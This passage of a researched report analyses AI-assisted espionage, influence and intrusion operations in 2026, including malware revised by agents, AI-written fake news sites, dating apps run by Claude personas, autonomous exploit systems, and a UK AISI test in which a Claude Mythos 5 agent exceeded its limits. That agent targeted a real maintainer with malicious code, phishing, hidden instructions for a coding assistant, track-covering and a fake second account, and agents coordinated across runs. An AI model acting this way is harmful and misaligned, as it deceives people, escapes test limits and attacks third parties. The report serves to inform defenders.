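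Espionage groups have long built their own malware and used it until defenders learned to recognise it, then had to spend time and skilled labour on a replacement. The argument is that if agents can make the replacement, the attacker loses much less time and labour to each detection.

Speed matters as well as cost. If defenders need *D* days to recognise a new version of some malware, and the attacker then needs *R* days to replace it, the malware goes unrecognised for *D* / (*D* + *R*) of the time. If both sides need six days, that share is half. If the attacker cuts the replacement time to six hours, it rises to 96%. If the defenders also cut their recognition time to six hours, it falls back to half.

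These times are invented. Anthropic doesn't report how often the agents revised the malware, how long each revision took or how long the new versions remained undetected. It says only that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past traditional detection faster than defenders can update it. The case shows that a group built such a loop, but not that it consistently outpaced the security companies.

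Microsoft provides some independent support. It saw the group revise its main malware rapidly, though one can't tell from revised files whether a person or an agent changed them. In another of the group's programs, Microsoft found detailed comments and a consistent style, which suggested AI might have helped write the code. As in the JadePuffer case, such comments are weak evidence of what an agent did by itself.

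The claim that the cost has moved onto defenders goes further than the claim about speed. It would be true only if revising malware were cheaper than detecting it, and Anthropic gives no figures for either. A security company can also spread the cost of one detection across all its customers. And a detection can do lasting damage to an espionage operation even if the next version of the malware gets through, because the victim may then investigate and find the intruder's other ways in. The published evidence supports the narrower conclusion that agents made it cheaper for this group to replace its malware.

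Using a commercial model also exposed the group to a new kind of defender, the model's provider. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes an earlier, simpler case in which a Russian-speaking developer used ChatGPT to write and correct Windows malware. The developer was trying to work faster, but using ChatGPT "provided an opportunity" to identify the threat early, OpenAI wrote in a passage quoted in Security Affairs' *OpenAI bans ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian, Chinese cyber ops*.

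The Russian spies had more time. Microsoft dates the group's AI-assisted phishing to February 2026 and described the hotel intrusions as ongoing at the end of July. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information with authorities and industry partners, but does not say when it first noticed them. As in the earlier campaigns, the bans could not undo the thefts or break-ins. Programs the agents had already written could keep running, and the group could replace Claude with an open-weight model.

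### Defences that don't depend on recognising malware

Anthropic limits its warning to "static detections alone", meaning tools that recognise a malicious file by its known features. Other tools look at what a program does. Microsoft lists alerts for suspicious behaviour, such as a program reading the passwords saved in a browser or setting itself to run at startup. A new version of the malware may look different but still need to do these things, so behavioural alerts make it harder to avoid detection by revising the code. Revision can still work because these alerts can miss attacks, and they can also flag harmless software.

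Much of the operation may not have needed malware on the victim's computer. The group took mail from the eight organisations by getting people to approve its logins. According to Anthropic, the group used stolen login details in the North African theft and gained access to live cameras through flaws in how the services checked permissions. Better detection of malicious files would probably have done little to stop these thefts, which are among the most serious in the case.

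To prevent account theft, Microsoft recommends passkeys, which replace passwords with a login tied to the genuine website and so don't work on a fake login page. But neither a passkey nor a second login check is much help when someone completes a genuine login on an intruder's behalf. For that problem, Microsoft recommends that organisations block the sign-in method the group abused wherever they don't need it. The method exists for devices that cannot show a normal login page, so many office workers could do without it.

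Microsoft also recommends systems that estimate how risky each login is and block risky ones or require further proof of identity. Travellers are difficult for these systems because a genuine login from a foreign hotel can also look unusual.

Organisations such as ministries can't fix the hotel Wi-Fi used to attack their staff, but they can tell staff to use mobile data instead, or give them equipment that sends their traffic through an encrypted connection to the organisation's own network. Microsoft advises travellers never to install an update offered by a Wi-Fi login page, and to check for updates through the device's own settings.

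All these measures are expensive or inconvenient, but an organisation doesn't have to redo them each time an attacker revises a file. This is the best reason to doubt that faster revision of malware will by itself give attackers a lasting advantage. However, the measures protect only the accounts and devices that an employer manages, which are unlikely to include a former official's personal WhatsApp account.

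### What outsiders can confirm

The hotel attacks have the best support from sources outside Anthropic. Paganini (2026), in *Hackers Hijack Hotel Wi-Fi to Steal Microsoft 365 Credentials*, recounts that the security company ReliaQuest first reported them on 23 July, describing compromised Wi-Fi equipment at hotels and conference centres. Microsoft had been watching the same activity since early May. According to Cimpanu (2026), in *Russia is behind the recent hotel WiFi hacks*, Microsoft's report showed a much larger and more complex campaign than the first coverage described.

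ReliaQuest thought the intruders wanted the accounts of corporate travellers, but Anthropic, which could see some of the group's work with Claude, found a particular interest in people connected with Ukraine. Both may be right, because traces on a hotel network show who the victims were, while a provider's records can show whom the operators were looking for.

Microsoft says it links the hotel attacks to Midnight Blizzard partly because the group's earlier operations used similar phishing techniques, stole email in similar ways and targeted similar victims. Anthropic published less than this about the identity of the Chinese group in 2025.

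| Part of the account | Support from outside Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Attacks through hotel Wi-Fi | ReliaQuest and Microsoft both observed them |
| Link to Midnight Blizzard | Microsoft made the link and explained its reasons |
| Theft of email through approved logins | Microsoft described the method but did not confirm the eight victims |
| Rapid revision of malware | Microsoft observed it but did not establish that agents did it |
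| AI use in much of the operation | Microsoft reported it after working with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Drone technology, WhatsApp accounts, camera feeds and North African records | None in the published reports |

Microsoft's account may not be fully independent evidence that the group used AI. The company says AI supported "a significant portion" of the group's operations, but it thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation and doesn't say which findings came from them. Anthropic relies on public reporting for the link to Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft may therefore be partly repeating Anthropic's evidence of AI use, while Anthropic may be partly repeating Microsoft's identification of the group.

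The evidence for the last row of the table comes from Anthropic's records. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) says Anthropic added the WhatsApp thefts, the camera access and the North African break-in to what Microsoft had reported. Anthropic doesn't name the victims of these thefts, so outsiders can't ask them what happened. It did publish indicators of compromise, which critics had said were missing from the report on the Chinese campaign.

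Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that many security experts welcomed the new report, but points out that it gives no overall figures for the misuse that Anthropic detects. Anthropic says that it chose notable cases that "aren't typical misuse". It also says that agents carried out or coordinated most of the operations in the report, but cases selected this way cannot show what share of espionage groups use agents, or even what share of the hackers who use Claude do.

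Companies may also stop publishing such cases. David Agranovich, a former Russia director at the US National Security Council who now works on security at Google, warned that some coverage would blame Claude without mentioning that the public knew about the misuse only because Anthropic had investigated it. "If we don’t incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they’ll stop," Agranovich wrote, as quoted by Martin.

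## Fabricated news sites and fake dating apps

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes operations that sought to influence people's beliefs or get their money without breaking into computers. An advertising agency ran a network of fabricated news sites, and an app studio ran dating apps on which most of the profiles were AI personas. Both relied on deceptive text that a model wrote and ordinary software delivered.

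### From a real article to a slanted copy

Anthropic traced the news network, which it calls GTG-54002, to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The network had about 70 websites posing as independent local newsrooms. Each had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the content to make it look popular. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, focusing on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

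Claude produced many of the articles by rewriting real journalists' stories with a political slant chosen for a particular country, and the network published them under the names of invented journalists. Claude sometimes slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. It also added politics to stories that had none and moved stories to unrelated regions without their original context. It wrote other articles from scratch.

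The operator always asked for articles in the same format. A chatbot might otherwise add a friendly remark before the headline or write twice as much as the page can hold, and somebody would have to tidy up the text. If every article arrives in labelled parts of a set length, with the web formatting already in place, a program can publish it without anyone reading it, and can serve 70 sites almost as easily as one.

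The network was highly automated, but it seems to have repeated a fixed series of steps, like the phishing software in Braunschweig. The published account contains no evidence that an agent planned its own work, or that the model changed its approach based on how articles had performed.

Running everything from one place also made the network easier to expose. Investigators linked the sites to a single Claude account through their shared infrastructure. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

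Anthropic says the network changed sides depending on who was paying, but it could not confirm the identity of any customer. Its best clue is a set of 318 articles about the DRC, less than 4% of the output, which typically supported the Congolese government. The articles were also designed to raise the sites' search rankings, an ordinary goal for an advertising agency, so the network may have been selling more than political influence.

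### The Breakout Scale

Anthropic compares the reach of such operations using a six-category scale that *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed for researchers who investigate influence operations while they are still running. The scale depends on whether a message "breaks out", meaning that it spreads from where the operators planted it to new communities. Anthropic rated eight of the nine influence operations in its report.

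| Category | How far the message spreads | Operations that Anthropic placed there |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | Political posts in Kenya |
| Two | Breakout on one platform, or several platforms with no breakout | The French agency's news sites; a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia; an Iranian opposition network |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakouts on them | Iranian state propaganda; fake news videos in Bangladesh; a campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates |
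| Four | Mainstream media carry it | A Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | None |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

The ratings are less consistent than they appear in the table. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three because they appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. Nimmo's definition puts the videos in Category Two, the same as the French agency's sites.

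Counting views instead can be very misleading. Nimmo gives the example of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose posts may have reached as many as 126 million American Facebook users. That number shows that the operation was big, but not how often each person saw the posts, whether fake accounts had inflated their popularity, or whether anybody changed their mind. Operators can also manufacture views. In the Malaysian case, Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account.

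The scale avoids some of these problems, but it measures only potential influence. A politician who repeats a false story in a debate may persuade nobody. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous measure is a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. None of the ratings in the table uses such a comparison.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out another limit of the scale, which is that it suits operations meant to go viral. Someone who wants a story to appear in search results may not need a large audience. Chatbots that search the web offer a similar way to spread a story. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers asked two language models, one of them a Claude model, about topics with little mainstream coverage. Both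 repeated contested or false claims from sites aligned with the Kremlin in about 70% of the 128 answers that GDI counted for each model. The questions were chosen to expose this weakness, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. But the result means that a site with hardly any human readers could still affect what people read elsewhere. There is no evidence that the French agency's sites did so.

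### Why thousands of articles found few readers

Most of the agency's articles drew little visible engagement from real people, and Anthropic found no sign that they had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation before the network could build an audience, but this only partly explains the low engagement. The sites were already publishing on 11 September 2025, and the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network had at least 11 weeks to find readers, and possibly much longer.

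Poor distribution seems a better explanation. A new website has no regular readers or name recognition. The X accounts that promoted the articles were also new, and their early followers included fake personas. The total of 8,913 articles also overstates the output for any one audience, since it averages about 127 for each of the 70 sites.

The Russian operation Storm-1516 got far more attention with far less text. According to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, it published five false stories aimed at France between December 2024 and March 2025, and they drew 55.8 million views. It did not appear to have a network of fake local news sites in France at that point, though it later added 139. Views are a crude measure, for the reasons above, but the number of articles clearly doesn't explain such an enormous gap.

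Small outlets can also reach many people if somebody with a larger audience repeats their stories. allAfrica's *How a Disinformation Network Is Destabilising the Alliance of Sahel States* describes one outlet with 2,000 followers on X and 20,000 on Facebook, and another with even fewer. Their campaigns reached millions of users, and journalists sometimes picked up the false stories. The Breakout Scale records jumps of this kind, and because of them Nimmo asks journalists, politicians and celebrities to check startling claims before repeating them.

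Writing ability probably doesn't limit these networks. Recorded Future (2025) found evidence that CopyCop, another network of fake news sites, was generating articles with small open-weight models that it ran itself. If those models write well enough for fake news sites, a model that writes better would help little.

### A radio station that already had listeners

In the Central African operation, GTG-04001, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to help produce daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station. The operator supplied the topics and talking points, which favoured Russia and the national government and attacked France. Claude turned them into scripts, briefings, graphics and social media posts that looked like the work of local journalists.

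Claude also did some of the station's office work. It wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, helped score the staff's articles, and recommended whom to keep and whom to dismiss. The operator also forged government documents. Claude refused the most dangerous request, which was to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

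The station's influence predates its use of AI. All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing Enemies* (2026) reports that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded it in 2017. In May 2024 the station published a story accusing a European aid consultant of being an American spy, which prompted many similar stories in the region. Leaked documents described in Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine* show a budget of nearly $100,000 for that month, part of which was for running the station. The station had dismissed an earlier investigation by the same journalists as "false allegations".

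These documents and outside investigators' work make this case easier to corroborate than most others in Anthropic's report. Anthropic began its own review after a tip from the organisation behind All Eyes on Wagner, which also independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

Nimmo meant Category Four for stories that spread from social media into the mainstream press. A broadcast on a station that Wagner set up is weak support for that rating, because the station is one of the places where the operation planted its message. The better grounds are that local news outlets carried the material and that the operators arranged for it to reach the national broadcaster. Anthropic gives no audience figures, so the rating shows that the operation had a channel to the public but not how many people listened or believed what they heard.

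In a separate case, people working for Russian state media used Claude as an editorial assistant. Anthropic matched some of Claude's output to published material, which ranged from text that went on air to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. Even an established outlet doesn't reach a large audience with everything it publishes. Claude made these newsrooms more productive, but their audiences came from years of investment in broadcasting.

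### Dating apps with three AI personas for every real person

The studio behind the dating apps, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001 and places in China, used Claude to build more than 20 apps aimed at American users and to run the personas that chatted with those users. It advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas held conversations with at least 25,000 people.

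Users swiped through profiles, about three-quarters of which were AI personas. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, and users had to buy more with the app's coins. The studio therefore earned money by keeping conversations going, whereas many romance scammers have to persuade victims to hand over their savings.

Claude wrote the personas' messages without a person approving each one. Its instructions were to hide that it was automated, deflect requests for photos or video calls, and move the conversation through a set series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visits, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

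Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or roughly 170,000 a day and an average of up to 94 per user. Matching that volume would take about 350 people, each writing one message a minute for eight hours a day, seven days a week. A dating persona had to stay believable for much longer than the messages in the phishing experiments, which measured whether a single message could get someone to click.

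The studio also recruited real people, paid them for each message, video call and social media follow, and mixed their profiles with the fake ones. These workers did what Claude couldn't, such as live video calls, which could convince a doubtful user that the app was genuine. They wrote little themselves; a smaller model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one.

The studio could add another persona at almost no cost, but it had to pay a person each time a user wanted to see a live face. Video generation may reduce this need, though the published account does not show the studio using it for live calls.

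### What the model could see, and what victims lost

Claude stayed in persona in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, which many people use knowing that they are talking to an AI. The conversations did not reveal how the studio made money or that it had promised users real people, so a safeguard that checked one exchange at a time would have had little basis for intervening.

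That doesn't excuse the replies in a small number of the sampled cases, where the model identified the harm in its reasoning but still answered as the persona. In some of these cases, users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

The financial damage is unknown because Anthropic does not report how many users paid, what they spent or how much the studio earned. People who confided in a partner who did not exist were also harmed in ways that were not financial. The figure of 25,000 counts people who talked to a persona, some of whom may have left without paying when their first allowance ran out. It covers only two weeks, so the total number of people deceived could be much higher.

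Operators of network intrusions, fake dating apps and fabricated news sites get different feedback on whether their deception is working. An intruder's agent gets an error message when a step fails. The studio behind a dating app can similarly see who keeps writing and who buys more coins. The operator of a fake news site can count clicks but can't see when a reader stops believing an article, which makes political persuasion harder to improve automatically and harder for outsiders to measure.

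A software update can close the flaw an intruder uses, but it can't correct a false belief or a misplaced attachment. Whoever provides the audience or handles the payments is therefore best placed to stop an operation that relies on deceiving people. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, told the other AI companies whose models it had used, and gave Apple and Google details of the apps. Anthropic doesn't say whether the app stores removed the apps, or whether anyone told the users who they had been talking to.

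## Automated intrusion systems reported in autumn 2026

Between September and December 2026, Google and Microsoft published several cases in which agents dealt mainly with computers rather than people, as in bulk password theft. In some of them, agents did most of the work of breaking in, with little or no deception.

### A credential theft in under six hours

On 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a criminal had used several agents to steal thousands of login details. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, the rented computers that run its software. The attacker then built a system of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions.

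Planning, building and running the theft took less than six hours, apparently not counting the original break-in. CyberInsider reports that once the system was running, the agents managed the scans and corrected errors without continuous human input. The login details belonged to third parties, so much of the damage was outside the organisation the criminal first entered.

A chatbot helped a criminal build the scaffolding for this system within an afternoon. Jacob Klein of Anthropic thought the scaffolding was the hardest part of the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. The spies' software had a harder job, though, because it had to track about 30 organisations through six phases, while this system repeated one kind of theft many times.

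"Thousands" is the number of passwords stolen, not the number that were useful. Some stolen passwords have expired and others open nothing of value, so they have to be sorted. Google found a separate system for doing this on a server that its operators had left exposed. The system could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and similar secrets, some of which gave access to AI services.

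Reports differ on who carried out the six-hour theft. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* names TeamPCP, a criminal group known for supply-chain attacks on software developers. SiliconANGLE describes only a suspected financially motivated attacker. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) discusses TeamPCP at length, but in connection with other attacks.

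Google did not present the theft as fully autonomous hacking. According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers saw only known techniques in the case but thought it was important because of how quickly and independently the agents had combined them.

### exploit_agent

*Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, published by Google Threat Intelligence Group on 16 November, describes a system called exploit_agent. The system turned published software fixes into attacks and launched them without waiting for approval.

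Google's investigators found the attacker's system on another exposed server, together with data stolen from victims. This evidence is unusually good because it includes the system itself, not just traces of its activity.

The stolen data is weaker evidence of what the agents achieved alone. The same server held separate scripts for guessing passwords and for keeping access to websites, so the data does not by itself show which victims exploit_agent had broken into. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes a comment in a configuration file that refers to an "exploit_agent pilot". If the operators were still testing the system, they seem to have done so on real organisations.

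The evidence that the operators spoke Russian consists of Russian-language comments like this one. Russian speakers live in many countries, and the person who wrote the file may not have run the attacks. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) leaves open whether a Russian speaker developed the system, operated it, or both. Google did not name a group or state.

The link to France is better supported. Data about the victims pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, but did not show why the operator attacked them. The operator may have chosen France deliberately, or may have found many French sites that had not installed the fixes.

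### Was a person missing at every stage?

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack run by AI with no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion". Otto quotes Google making a narrower claim, that attackers had managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" without a person. This covers getting into a system but not everything an intruder does afterwards.

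Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, described the same scope to Information Age: finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain access. Vanderlee called the case "the first example that we identified". Other companies may have missed earlier examples, or found them and not disclosed them.

People clearly did some of the work. In *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, Riley (2026) mentions a comment telling whoever set up the system to enter the access keys for the AI models "right here, not in the chat". The instruction makes sense only if a person was expected to read it. Somebody also had to obtain the keys, connect the models, start the system and decide what to do with the stolen data.

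This setup work does not rule out calling exploit_agent autonomous. It seems to have reached the highest degree of autonomy for the break-in, but Google does not claim this for the rest of the attack. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, gave the most careful description when he told Information Age that the system was set up to go from a published fix to an attempted break-in "without a person steering each step".

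Earlier cases that companies described as autonomous differ in where people came in.

| Case | What people did beforehand | What people did during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign, 2025 | Built the software and chose about 30 targets | Made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack |
| JadePuffer's first attack, 2026 | Chose the victim, set up servers and probably obtained a password | No known intervention |
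| Six-hour credential theft, 2026 | Broke into a cloud system and assembled the agents | Did not need to give continuous input |
| exploit_agent, 2026 | Set up the system and gave it access to models | Approved nothing between a published fix and the attack |

Removing the approval step saves little time in any one attack, since the Chinese group's reviews took between two and 20 minutes. But it removes a limit on the number of attacks, because one operator who spends ten minutes on each approval can approve only 48 attacks in an eight-hour day. The reviewers in the Chinese campaign also had to catch results that the model had invented, so a system without reviewers will launch more attacks that don't work.

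Google's earlier statements make it less clear whether exploit_agent crossed a threshold. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April Sandra Joyce, Google's vice-president for threat intelligence, said fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet widespread. Riley writes that in September Google had still seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use, and that exploit_agent changed this. CyberInsider reports the September statement more narrowly, as referring to systems that find and exploit previously unknown flaws. On that wording, exploit_agent did not cross the threshold, because it exploited flaws that software makers had already fixed.

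### Twenty-two unknown flaws in one month

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it or has a fix. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Attacks that systems like exploit_agent build from published fixes would not add to this count, so they do not explain the rise.

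Chance alone is a poor explanation. If exploited zero-days turned up independently at an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 440 months. Such a month is more likely than that because a single campaign can add more than one zero-day to the total. In late August, for example, attackers combined two previously unknown flaws in print management software from the Australian company PaperCut.

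The PaperCut case also shows that attackers can use AI without adding to the zero-day count. Riley reports that researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Four days after disclosure, attackers who probably also relied on language models hit hundreds of organisations. The flaws were public by then, so this campaign would not have raised the count.

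The increase in known zero-days could have other causes. Markovic reports that disclosures of flaws, as well as exploits, nearly doubled between January and August. If more people look for flaws and more investigators look for attacks, the number of known zero-days can rise even if attackers work as before. AI may have contributed to that too, by helping defenders search.

Attributing the rise to attackers' use of AI would require knowing how they found each of the 22 flaws. According to Information Age, Google had reported in May that an attacker used AI to help discover a flaw and write the exploit. That makes it plausible that AI contributed to the rise, but one case isn't enough to estimate how much.

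Counting published exploits would be even worse. Fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language common on websites, came out on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Otto describes them as probably AI-generated.

### CyberStrikeAI and the internet provider

Few attackers need to build their own system. Criminals and spies can download published agent frameworks that automate parts of penetration testing, a service in which companies pay specialists to attack their networks and report the weaknesses.

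On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one such framework, ARTEX, since at least August. According to Markovic, the targets included organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and energy. Two weeks earlier, Google and its incident-response business Mandiant had published advice for defenders in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). Riley describes attackers using other frameworks against the US aerospace sector and a wide range of organisations in Asia. In live intrusions, these frameworks mostly automated particular steps, so they were less autonomous than Google claimed exploit_agent was.

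Microsoft and the security company Trend have both tied campaigns to another public framework, CyberStrikeAI. Microsoft's most detailed case, described in Maniath and Jasmin's *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (2026), published on 1 December, is a breach of an unnamed internet provider. The intruders reached subscriber records and compromised three more servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

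*Microsoft Says AI Hacking Tool Breached an ISP in 13 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the intruders began querying the records, which included names, addresses and telephone numbers, after about seven minutes, and that defenders contained the operation after a few hours.

These times run from the first command that Microsoft could recover. The intruders may have done earlier work that left no trace, such as surveying the provider or preparing the attack. They took thirteen minutes to spread after that command, but breaching the company may have taken longer.

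The evidence of AI use is indirect. *Microsoft Links Linux Intrusion at Internet Provider to AI-Assisted Activity* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports that Microsoft connected infrastructure used in the intrusion to CyberStrikeAI. But a person can also type commands from a server that runs an agent framework, and an ordinary script can work just as fast as an agent. The intruders' quick recovery from failed steps is better evidence, as it was in the JadePuffer case, though a skilled person with prepared tools might also recover quickly. Microsoft found no evidence that the attack was fully autonomous (AIAIAI.FYI, *Microsoft*, 2026).

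Microsoft suspects that seven other intrusions involved similar tools. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Microsoft links AI-driven attacks to ISP and rail provider intrusions* (2026) lists the victims as a government organisation, a retailer, a telecommunications and payments company, a national rail operator, a business school, a university and a hosting company. Microsoft could not definitively link the intrusions to one attacker. The variety of victims could reflect one attacker who targets whatever the scans find, or several attackers who downloaded the same software.

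Whether or not a person directed every step at the internet provider, an employee who read the first alert after ten minutes would have been too late to protect the subscriber records. Containing the intrusion within hours limited what the intruders could do next, but only restrictions already in place could have kept them from the data. Industrial Cyber Brief recommends separate login details for each system and a second login check, so that a password stolen from one server is of little use on another.

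### Stolen accounts, open-weight models and the limits of bans

AI companies usually respond to such attacks by closing the accounts involved. Google disrupted several of the campaigns described in its September report by disabling accounts and other resources, according to SecurityBrief US. Closing accounts works best against an attacker who has a single account in their own name with one provider.

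Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers reach AI models through stolen login details and fraudulent accounts, and that one Chinese espionage group used software to switch between models from different companies. If one provider bans such a group, it may just move to a competitor. exploit_agent was connected to several leading commercial models and to others running on local hardware, so no single company could have shut it down by withdrawing access.

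Misuse is also harder to stop when the attacker uses a legitimate customer's account. In one intrusion, an attacker used a leaked key to enter an organisation's cloud system, turned on AI services there and tried to obtain more computing power. The victim was in effect paying for the attacker's AI. Closing the account stops the misuse but also cuts off the victim, and the attacker can switch to another stolen key.

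The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that underground prices for stolen AI access more than doubled in 2026. Demand has grown, which would raise prices by itself. Bans may also have made working accounts scarcer, which would mean the bans have some effect, but it's impossible to tell from prices alone whether they contributed to the increase.

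When attackers run an open-weight model themselves, no AI company can see their requests or close their account. The Hacker News reported in September that Google suspects UNC6508, a Chinese espionage group, of breaking into cloud systems and running an open-weight model there. According to SecurityWeek, the group had spent several years spying on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America.

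Banning attackers from closed models can still reduce what they are able to do, because those who have to switch to open-weight models lose a good deal of hacking capability. This holds only as long as the best closed models are better at hacking than the open-weight ones, as they were on AISI's simulated company network in August.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, tried to make a later open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less dangerous before release by removing cyberattack material from its training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement.

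The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack required five successes in a row, each as likely as a success on the test, the chance of completing it would fall from about 61% to 35%. This assumption is crude for the same reasons as in the calculation for AISI's ranges, and retries would narrow the gap.

The result also suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes from general skill at programming and solving problems, which a developer can't remove without making the model less useful. Unlike refusals and bans, leaving material out of training still has an effect after someone downloads the model. But people with the weights can train the model further and may be able to restore some of what Moonshot left out.

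### Noisy attacks on familiar weaknesses

According to Markovic, Google's researchers write that current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to detect. An agent that tries many things quickly also fails at many of them, and each failure can set off an alarm.

How much early detection helps depends on what the attacker wants. A spy who hopes to read a ministry's email for a year loses a great deal if the ministry notices on the first day. Extortionists such as the affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group whose data thefts continued that autumn, need only enough time to copy the files, and they reveal the theft themselves when they demand money. An alarm helps against them only if somebody acts on it before they finish copying.

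Google found that the intrusions still relied on stolen passwords and unpatched systems. These weaknesses are mostly old, so defenders know what to fix, and their main challenge is fixing it quickly.

Michael Coates cited to Congress a median of 32 days to install a fix on devices that connect networks to the internet. At that pace, an organisation is exposed for 22 days if attackers need ten days to write an exploit, and for 31 days if AI cuts their time to one day. Installing the fix in a week would then reduce the exposure to six days. In this example, faster installation removes more exposure than AI adds, but it is difficult for hospitals and factories that can't easily switch their systems off. It also doesn't protect against a zero-day, for which no fix exists yet.

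Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier as the models improve. The known cases may also be noisier than those still undiscovered, because investigators are more likely to find careless attackers. Google learned about exploit_agent and the system for sorting stolen passwords because their operators had left servers open to the internet. A similar system on a properly secured server would be much harder to find.

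## The UK government test in which an agent tried to deceive a software maintainer

People intended all the real attacks described so far, but in July 2026 an agent attacked strangers without being asked to. While AISI was testing models on its cyber ranges, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used its internet connection to pick out a software developer who had nothing to do with the test, then tried to trick the developer into accepting malicious code.

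### The test and the count

AISI was comparing an existing range with a new, more difficult one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total, and each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The agents worked in a sandbox that isolated them from AISI's other systems. But to measure the most a model could do, AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block hacking.

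In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that targeted people or organisations outside the test or otherwise went beyond its limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs to Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
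| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The runs were also not fully independent. According to The Record, agents in separate runs discovered each other through GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They shared login details and left each other instructions, so one agent's decision to go outside the test could make it easier for the next to do the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious. It made attack tools in the test environment reachable from the public internet, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

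The other five models had no incidents, but this is weak evidence that they were safer than Mythos 5. They had about nine runs each on average, and a model that misbehaved in 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did, would have about a one in eight chance of having no incidents in nine runs.

### A malicious contribution and two invented programmers

Anyone on GitHub can propose a change to an open-source project, and the project's maintainer decides whether to accept it. Getting malicious code accepted would be a supply-chain attack on everyone who installs the software.

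The agent first searched GitHub for projects that matched the theme of the exercise and found a developer whose email address used a domain that also appeared in the test network's records. It inferred that the developer was part of the exercise and that infecting the developer's software would give it access to the target network, but the records showed only that machines on the network had looked up some widely used services.

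The agent then submitted a change containing code that would install malware. It also sent spear-phishing emails to the maintainer and another developer, some with malicious downloads, and planted hidden instructions meant for the maintainer's AI coding assistant. If the maintainer didn't approve the code, the agent might still get in by infecting the maintainer's computer or misleading the assistant.

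Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, was the first to object, warning the maintainer that the code was malicious. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on AISI's technical report and an interview with Reuters, the agent then tried to cover its tracks, argued with Demir in the public discussion and pressed the maintainer to accept the change. It also used a second account it had created to pose as a satisfied user of the software who had reviewed the code.

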